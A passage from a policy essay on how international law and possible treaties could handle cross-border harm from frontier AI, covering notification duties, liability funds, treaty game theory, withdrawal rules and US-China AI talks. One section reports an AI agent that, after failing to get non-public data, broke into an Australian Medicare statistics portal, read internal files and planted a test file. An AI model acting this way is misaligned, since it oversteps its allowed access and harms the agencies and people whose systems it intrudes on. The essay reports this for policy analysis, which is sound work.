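| Law of the sea, Article 198 | Actual or imminent damage from pollution | A state that learns of it warns states likely to suffer and the competent international bodies | Immediately |
| Nuclear accident convention | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety there | The state with the facility warns affected states, directly or through the IAEA | "Forthwith" |
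| International Health Regulations | An event that may become an international emergency | The state where it occurs informs the World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of assessing it |
| 2001 articles (not a treaty) | An emergency in a hazardous activity | The state of origin warns states likely to suffer | Without delay |

The health rules are the most useful to copy because they give officials a test for deciding whether to report an outbreak. A government asks whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must report the outbreak, even without proof of damage in another country. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

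Governments do not always comply with their duty to report outbreaks. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Honest reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. An AI company that reports an accident likewise risks lawsuits and new rules, so a treaty might promise lower penalties to companies that report on time.

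### Harm from millions of sources

The Trail arbitration concerned a single smelter, but climate damage comes from emissions in every country over more than a century, so no victim can trace a flood to a particular power station. Small island states saw this problem early. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on their behalf that industrial countries finance an insurance pool to pay for damage from rising seas, but negotiators left it out of the climate convention.

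Governments use the term "loss and damage" for harm that countries can no longer avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. The Paris Agreement has an article on it, but the decision that adopted the agreement states that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, the parties agreed to create a fund for loss and damage. The fund can help victims without proof of who harmed them, but contributions are voluntary, so the countries that did most of the harm decide how much to give. By late 2025 governments had pledged roughly $800 million, while estimates of the losses in developing countries run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

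Small island states then turned to the courts. On 21 May 2024 the law of the sea tribunal found unanimously that greenhouse gases absorbed by the oceans are marine pollution, according to BIICL's *Reflections on the ITLOS Advisory Opinion*. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. IISD's *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change* reports that the judges called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and linked the measures to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, though the measures may vary with a country's means.

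According to a summary in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, the duty also requires states to supervise private companies, and diligent governments have the same protection as in the 2011 opinion. The tribunal did not consider what a state owes after it breaches the duty.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that customary law requires all states, including those outside the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A government can breach this duty by failing to regulate companies' emissions, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. It may then have to stop, and to pay compensation if the victim can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The judges added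 that a state remains responsible for its breach even if others contributed to the same harm.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one suggests that a country could not escape every duty on AI by refusing to join a treaty. The argument has limits, because the judges relied on decades of environmental declarations, treaties and practice, and governments have built up nothing comparable on AI.

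### The breach of the Medicare portal

The breach that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September shows how much of this law applies to AI. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government tabled in parliament.

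OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September they emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

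The agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it saw "aggregated medical statistics" but no individual's records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact relatively minor and the delay unacceptable. OpenAI apologised and said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

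### Who owed Australia a warning

Existing international law probably didn't require anyone to warn of the breach. The notification treaties cover pollution, radiation and disease. The duty to warn from the Corfu Channel case applies to a government that knows of the danger, but a company, OpenAI, discovered the breach. Australia and the United States both belong to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which permits governments to volunteer information but doesn't require them to.

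National laws are little better. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, so the duty falls on the victim, and this agent took no personal information. California requires developers of frontier AI to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines those incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and the risk of catastrophe. It does not require developers to notify foreign governments.

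A treaty could require each party to make its developers warn the affected country directly and copy their own government. Routing the warning through Washington would only add another delay. But a deadline alone would have removed only about a third of the delay in this case.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened | Rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | A duty to monitor agents while they run |
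| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A deadline for notice |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning had not reached the prime minister's office | A contact point that someone staffs at all hours |

Under a rule like WHO's, Australia would have heard by about 13 August. An earlier warning would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely. The nuclear accident convention deals with the last delay by requiring each party to name a contact point that other governments can reach at any time. The first notice should also be confidential, since publicity before Services Australia had fixed the flaw would have helped other intruders.

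Deadlines also need enforcement. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that Services Australia had to report over seven years. In 71 per cent of cases, the agency reported the breach 50 days or more after learning of it. OpenAI, which had no clear duty to report, took about 29 days.

Australia can require AI companies to report breaches without a treaty. Laws planned for 2027 may do so, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI would probably comply because it has many Australian customers. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also offers to work with the government on how developers disclose such incidents. Barbados has far fewer customers and so less leverage, but a treaty would give it the same right to a warning as Australia.

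### What the United States should have done

If the no-harm rule covers AI, the 2001 articles would require the American government to license hazardous AI work before it begins and to base each licence on an assessment of the risk to other countries. When private companies do the work, the International Law Commission limits the state's duty to making suitable rules and applying them, so officials would not have to supervise each training run themselves. In June 2026, no federal law required OpenAI to obtain a licence or an assessment.

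Whether that was a breach depends partly on what a well-informed government could have foreseen. Under the 2001 articles, a state is not responsible for harm it could not have foreseen, but it must keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. In early 2026 American officials might have argued that nobody expected a research assistant to break into a foreign government's server. They could not argue that after the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Reasonable rules would now include isolated test environments, live monitoring and the power to stop a run. Because of the *Alabama* award, American officials would also find it difficult to argue that Congress had never given them the necessary powers.

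However, the United States told a UN group in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show that due diligence is a general obligation in international law. Australia has taken a broader view of what a state owes when harm comes from computers on its territory. Under a voluntary UN norm from 2015, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. Australia could not easily have a court settle the disagreement, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

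*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. States must protect life from threats as varied as disease and natural disasters. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has found that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. The paper concludes that a state which lets companies develop dangerous AI must therefore protect people abroad as well as at home.

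This argument applies only to serious threats to life, so it fits a model that could help design a pathogen much better than it fits the Medicare portal. Courts also disagree about how far human rights duties reach. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that young Portuguese people had brought against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. The United States also takes a narrow view and has never accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. The no-harm rule is a safer basis for a treaty, because it is a duty between states and does not depend on jurisdiction over the victim.

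### Who would pay

Australia had to spend some staff time on the Medicare breach and investigate it. It could try to recover the expense from OpenAI in Australian courts. A claim against the United States would require proof that poor regulation caused the breach, and even a successful claim might bring little money. In 2010, for example, the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills on a shared river. Argentina had not proved any pollution, so the court declared that Uruguay had broken its obligation but awarded no compensation. International law also treats a formal apology as a remedy. Australia has already received an apology, but from a company rather than a state.

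A victim with larger losses, such as the Barbadian bank in the question put to Mottley, would need more. Existing systems divide the cost in different ways.

| System | Who pays first | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | The company, for damage from its wrongful acts | The sponsoring state, only for damage that its own failure caused |
| Oil spills from tankers | The shipowner's insurer, usually without proof of fault, up to a limit | International funds that oil importers finance, up to a higher limit |
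| American nuclear power, 1957 | The reactor operator's insurer | The federal government |
| Objects that fall from space | The state that launched them, without proof of fault | Nobody, because that state owes the full amount |
| Climate loss and damage | Governments that choose to contribute | Nobody |

The space rule is the most generous to victims. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed. Governments are also liable for private launches, which gives them a reason to make launch companies buy insurance. But states accepted this rule in 1972, when governments ran nearly all launches, and the American government is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for harm caused by OpenAI's agents.

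Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares several of these systems and finds pooled funds, layered insurance and compensation without proof of fault the most promising. Fault is hard to prove with AI because outsiders cannot easily see why a model acted as it did, and several companies may have contributed to what it did. Insurers have begun to cover small, measurable losses but are much less able to cover a catastrophe, which is why the American nuclear law of 1957 added government cover on top of a first layer of 50 to 65 million dollars in private insurance.

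The main objection to public money is that taxpayers would cover the losses of a profitable industry, whose companies might take less care as a result. Tran accepts this objection and finds little support among scholars for schemes that the state finances entirely, unless governments take part in the risky work or benefit from it directly. The paper does not propose an institution, since countries competing in AI are unlikely to agree on one.

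The tanker system avoids most of this difficulty because the industry pays for both layers. A levy on frontier developers could finance a similar fund, and the few companies that paid it would have a reason to press one another to be careful. Copying the tanker system would require a new treaty. In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed principles on compensation for cross-border harm, including liability without fault, but they are not binding and, like its 2001 articles, cover only physical harm.

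### Accidents that look like attacks

A state is responsible for what its own organs do. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that this rule is enough to make a state responsible when its army or intelligence service uses an AI system, even if no person chose the target. The system is not a legal person that could be held responsible instead. The acts of a private company's agent are the state's only if the state directed or adopted them. The US government did neither in the Medicare case, so it could be responsible only for poor supervision.

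A victim may not know whether harm was accidental or deliberate. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert notes that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act. Australia had weeks to investigate, but in a military crisis leaders might have minutes. A quick warning is therefore useful even when an accident does no damage. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Rival AI powers could make the same promise about out-of-control agents without agreeing on anything else.

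### Harm that leaves no physical trace

The Medicare breach probably falls outside the 2001 articles, because reading files has no physical consequences. The articles would probably cover an agent that cut the power to a hospital. A frozen payment system falls between these cases, because people lose money but nothing breaks. Lawyers have a similar disagreement about war. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations, could not agree on whether a loss of function without physical damage makes an operation an "attack".

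Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the argument by using different tests for warnings and compensation. Unauthorised entry into a government system or essential service could require a warning even if it did no damage, much as the health rules require a report before an outbreak crosses a border. Compensation could depend on measurable losses, including the cost of repairing systems and restoring data.

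Slow harms, such as a decline in the reliability of public information, would meet neither test. Like climate damage, they have many sources, and governments may accept no more than a voluntary fund for them.

### Models that run in several countries

A company might train a model in Texas and run it in a Norwegian data centre for a customer in Singapore, whose AI agent then hacks a bank in Barbados. Under the 2001 articles, each state with jurisdiction over a hazardous activity must take care, separately and, where appropriate, jointly. The judges of 2011 added that if several states sponsor a mining company, the victim can normally claim the full amount from any of them that is liable. This helps the victim but is hard on Norway, whose officials may know little about the data centre beyond its heavy electricity use.

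Shipping has a simpler rule. The International Law Commission gives the state where a ship is registered the duty to prevent harm the ship might cause while passing through another country's waters. An AI treaty could similarly require each frontier model to be registered in one state, which would supervise its developer wherever the model ran. To keep companies from choosing a lenient register, other parties would need the right to refuse models from registers that failed an audit.

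Registration would not work for a model that anyone can download. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the law has not settled whether the American developer shares the blame. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, the developer's home state would have to take most of its precautions before release.

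## Whether the leading powers would join and stay

A treaty that makes a developer's home state responsible for precautions has no effect if that state doesn't join. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. If every country except these two joined, they could agree on how to use AI and on what terms to buy it, but would have little say over how anyone trained the most capable models.

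No one can make a state join a treaty, and nearly all treaties let their members leave. A treaty on frontier AI therefore has to be worth joining and worth staying in for each of the leading powers.

### Ten states and a costly promise

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in the 1990s for environmental treaties. He looked for self-enforcing agreements, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

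Suppose there are ten equal states, and each can restrain a dangerous activity. A state that does so lowers its own payoff by 3.5 but raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *k* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

| States that restrain themselves | Result for each of them | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
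| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

Four is the smallest group that gains anything, and it is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would each be losing 0.5 and would give up, so the state that left would end with nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying outside, so it stays out. The ten states together gain 26, compared with the 65 they could have had.

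Changing the cost of restraint changes how many states take part, but the result is still disappointing. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten states would have to take part, and each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, two states would restrain themselves and the other eight would not. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members or achieve a lot, but usually not both. The climate convention, with its 198 parties, fits this pattern fairly well.

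### What penalties and payments change

In the example, a state that joins an existing group gives up 3.5 and gains 1, a net loss of 2.5. The state will join if something makes staying outside worse by more than 2.5.

Trade restrictions can induce states to join a treaty. Suppose that, in a group of ten states, members stop trading with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each trading partner it loses. Four members can impose a loss of only 2, which is too little to attract a fifth. Six can impose a loss of 3, so a seventh state joins, the loss for the remaining outsiders grows, and soon all ten are members. Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. If a member also loses 0.5 for each outsider it stops trading with, the treaty needs eight members before the rest will join. This is a good reason to combine trade restrictions with a high threshold for entry into force,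 as the ozone treaty did, because restrictions by a few small countries would achieve nothing.

Members can also pay outsiders to join. The original four could give each of the other six slightly more than 2.5, about 15 in all, and would still end up with 2.75 each instead of 0.5. But the payments make leaving more attractive to each of the four. A country that left would get 9 instead of 2.75, and the other three could cover its share of the payments and still each come out 0.5 ahead. So a fund works only if something else keeps the donors in the treaty.

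Penalties are harder to use in AI than the example suggests. The United States already keeps its best chips from China, and it tightened the restrictions again in the week of the November summit, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. China faces this penalty whether or not it joins a treaty, so the penalty gives it no reason to join unless Washington offers to lift it. Such an offer may also be losing value. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was trying to build its own, though he thinks China is many years behind.

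### When two states matter most

A model of ten equal states describes AI poorly. Suppose instead that restraint by the United States gives every state a benefit of 3, as does restraint by China, while restraint by each of the other eight gives every state 0.5. If all ten restrain themselves, each still receives 10 and still gives up 3.5.

Now the two powers can form a stable pact alone, and each gets 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. If one quits, the other would lose 0.5 by continuing, so it stops too and the quitter gets nothing. The other eight states get 6 each without restraining themselves. Without either power, all eight would have to restrain themselves to gain anything, and each would get 0.5.

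This looks encouraging, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that both powers would lose the same amount through restraint. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and assumes that both governments would expect large economic benefits from unrestricted development. As the leader, the United States probably has more of those benefits to lose. If it lost more than 6 through restraint, it would refuse the pact even if China accepted.

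The other assumption is that each side notices at once when the other stops complying. A government that cheats in secret gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5. In AI it also gains an advantage over its rival, which the model doesn't include. So the two-power pact is stable only with good verification, and each member loses more from another's cheating when there are fewer members.

### Rules for entry into force

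A treaty that takes effect only once ratifications reach a set threshold addresses a government's fear of being bound while its rivals are not. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had produced about 17 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

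The Paris Agreement used the same two thresholds for taking effect but counted the whole world's emissions. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38 per cent of them, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption and four days before Donald Trump was first elected president.

The drafters of the nuclear test ban wanted to be sure of every state that might be able to build a bomb, so they listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could enter into force. Nine of the 44 are missing: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt, Iran and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. During the talks, India objected to being listed and tried to block the text. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty out of force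 for every other country, and several are waiting for one another to ratify.

The test ban has done some good even though it has not entered into force. Its preparatory commission runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. No other country is known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025. Governments that cannot bring an AI treaty into force could likewise start building the means to monitor compliance.

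If an AI treaty took effect only once its members held a set share of the world's computing power, any threshold above 25 per cent would require the United States to join, on Epoch AI's estimate. Only a threshold above 85 per cent would also require China. That is very high, but it makes sense for a limit on training, since neither country would accept the limit without the other. Listing two or three countries that must join would be simpler and have the same effect. The list in the test ban treaty wrongly included many states whose absence the others could have tolerated. Rules on warnings or compensation don't need a threshold.

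### Rules for leaving

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Notice period | Reasons required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Three years after it takes effect for the state | One year | None | Nobody yet |
| Paris Agreement | Three years after it takes effect for the state | One year | None | The United States, twice |
| Law of the sea convention | Any time | One year | None, though a state may give some | Nobody |
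| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Any time | Three months | "Extraordinary events" that have jeopardised the state's "supreme interests" | North Korea, though others dispute it |

The waiting time in the Paris Agreement kept the United States in for most of Donald Trump's first term. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but he could not give notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. Joe Biden won and brought the country back in February 2021. The second departure was quicker because the three-year wait before a country can give notice had long passed. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States was out a year later.

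A state that leaves the law of the sea convention remains bound by any parts of it that are also customary law, and it must still pay what it owes. These continuing obligations may be one reason why no state has tried to leave.

The NPT asks for reasons, and a departing state must send them to the UN Security Council, but nobody has the power to reject them. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it argued that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. A three-month clause gave other governments hardly any time to respond. (Finke's appendix gives the notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

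### How an AI agreement might end

Finke surveyed how eight earlier agreements deal with their own end, including the NPT, the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships. None of them sets a test for when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. They mostly cover what happens if a state wants to leave before then. This is a serious gap for AI, because a limit on training also holds back medicine and economic growth, and governments will want to know what would allow them to lift it.

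Finke considers a five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the compute used in training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. These conditions would address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on ozone, but Finke would apply the limits from the first day and postpone only the rules for relaxing them.

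The cap is most vulnerable in its fifth year, because a government that wanted it to end could refuse every proposed condition and every extension. Finke admits that companies expecting an agreement to expire would spend the time before then preparing to race. The NPT had a better arrangement, with a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it for all of them. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Finke does mention letting a smaller group of signatories decide.

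The proposal also allows a party to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a hypothetical case of the most likely reason for leaving, in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest schedule for a planned one-gigawatt centre (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) is twelve months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

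This reasoning protects the state that leaves, but the states that stay need time to respond. A member that already has the chips would not have to build anything, so it could prepare its training run during the four months and start on the day the notice expired. China would then have had four months' warning of an American run, or the United States of a Chinese one, which is better than no warning but leaves little time to negotiate.

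One solution would be to make the notice period depend on the reason for leaving. A member could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building such a data centre, and after a year or more otherwise. Another model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Finke also surveyed. It requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear power has joined that treaty, so no government has tested the rule when it mattered. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

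### What the two powers have done before

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Joined in 1970 | Joined in 1992 |
| Ozone treaty | Joined in 1988 | Joined in 1991 |
| Climate convention | Joined in 1992, announced withdrawal in January 2026 | Joined in 1993 |
| Law of the sea convention | Never joined | Joined in 1996 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Joined in 1997 | Joined in 1997 |
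| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996, rejected by the Senate in 1999 | Signed in 1996, never ratified |
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed in 1998, never ratified | Joined in 2002, without a target |
| Paris Agreement | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021, left in 2026 | Joined in 2016 |

American presidents have often negotiated treaties that they could not get through the Senate, where approval takes two thirds of the votes. In 1997, before the Kyoto talks finished, senators voted 95 to 0 against any climate deal that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. Thirty-four senators declared in 2012 that they opposed the law of the sea convention, just enough to block it, although the navy and the main business lobby supported it. Barack Obama avoided the Senate by joining the Paris Agreement on his own authority, but this made it easy for his successor to leave.

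On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the climate convention. Because withdrawal requires one year's notice, the United States is still a party in December 2026 and will be until at least January 2027, though it no longer takes part. A later president who wanted to rejoin the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid or a new vote would be needed.

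China has joined almost all of these treaties and left none, but it has taken on lighter obligations. It had no target under Kyoto and chose its own under Paris, where it currently pledges to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. It ignored the South China Sea ruling but stayed in the law of the sea convention. China's membership is therefore easier to get and more likely to last, but it is weaker evidence that China will make sacrifices. Its action against the illegal CFC-11 factories is a partial exception.

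Both countries have accepted real limits and inspections under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, when their industries had alternatives or wanted the rules and their armed forces had little to lose. Frontier AI meets neither condition today. American companies have begun to ask for common rules, which helps, but the armed forces of both countries want the technology.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

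The agreements between the United States and China so far are quite modest. During trade talks in September 2026, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that trade mechanism, but the Biden administration had held a similar meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides did not hold another before Biden left office.

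Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In separate statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

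A commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November session should cover. The two sides would first have to define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent instead said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping them under human control.

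It is unclear whether the session of the U.S.-China AI dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the session. Five days later, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for November. Two days before the summit, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

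In the American account of the summit, given by Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the rule as covering only "major" operations, which would leave out a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. In 2024, Biden and Xi had stated more narrowly that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

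These arrangements are not a treaty, so either side can drop them without notice. They also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

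### China's plans for global institutions

China also wants institutions open to everyone. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered the city as its headquarters.

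The proposals give every state a seat and promise developing countries technology, training and a part in setting standards. They contain much less on limits for frontier developers, and no provision would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. Many governments understandably like this approach, which is roughly the reverse of MIRI's draft treaty. In Barrett's terms, an organisation can have any number of members if it requires little restraint from them.

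The United States has been building a smaller group, including through a deal with nine other countries on AI supply chains. Asked about the deal in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Three days later in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). So China prefers a universal body with light duties, the United States prefers a small group or private talks, and neither has proposed a universal treaty with strict limits.

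### Starting with two states or with all of them

The model implies that it is better to start with two countries, the United States and China. They could agree on a limit on AI training faster than 190 governments could, and the other 188 could not set one without them. There are good precedents for widening a deal afterwards. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere after less than two weeks of final talks. They then opened the treaty to everyone, and more than 100 states signed within months, though France and China refused and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together, which did a lot to make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

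Small states have a strong claim to more than an invitation to sign. A channel between the United States and China would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In the two-power example above, the other eight states gained 6 without contributing, but only because the example assumed that the powers would restrain what endangers everyone. They may restrain only what they fear from each other. They could agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and the best models out of other countries' hands, and still leave a bank in Barbados as exposed as before.

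The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, presenting identical texts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Before signing, the countries without nuclear weapons won several changes that helped make the treaty acceptable to nearly every country, including a promise to negotiate on disarmament and regular conferences to review progress. But the promise had no deadline or means of enforcement, and resentment over it led most of the world's states to vote for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. An AI treaty drafted in the same way would need to give other countries something they could claim, such as a right to be warned, a share of a compensation fund or supervised access to models.

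Some of those countries also have more bargaining power than they did in 1967, because they supply the chip industry or, like the Gulf states and Malaysia, host large data centres. Companies could evade a pact that ignored these countries. If the United States and China capped training at home, their companies would have a strong reason to do it elsewhere.

The two approaches can run side by side because they suit different rules. Limits on training need the United States and China to join first, strict verification, and a rule that the treaty takes effect for both or neither. Incident warnings, compensation and help for poorer countries are useful with only a few dozen members, and states can start on them in 2027 whether or not the United States takes part. The treaty covering these measures could include a standing invitation to the two powers and a clause that lets its members join any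 limit the powers agree on, with a vote on changes to it. Australia, Singapore and Barbados would have some practice in running a treaty, and a text of their own to bargain with, by the time an American government wanted to negotiate.
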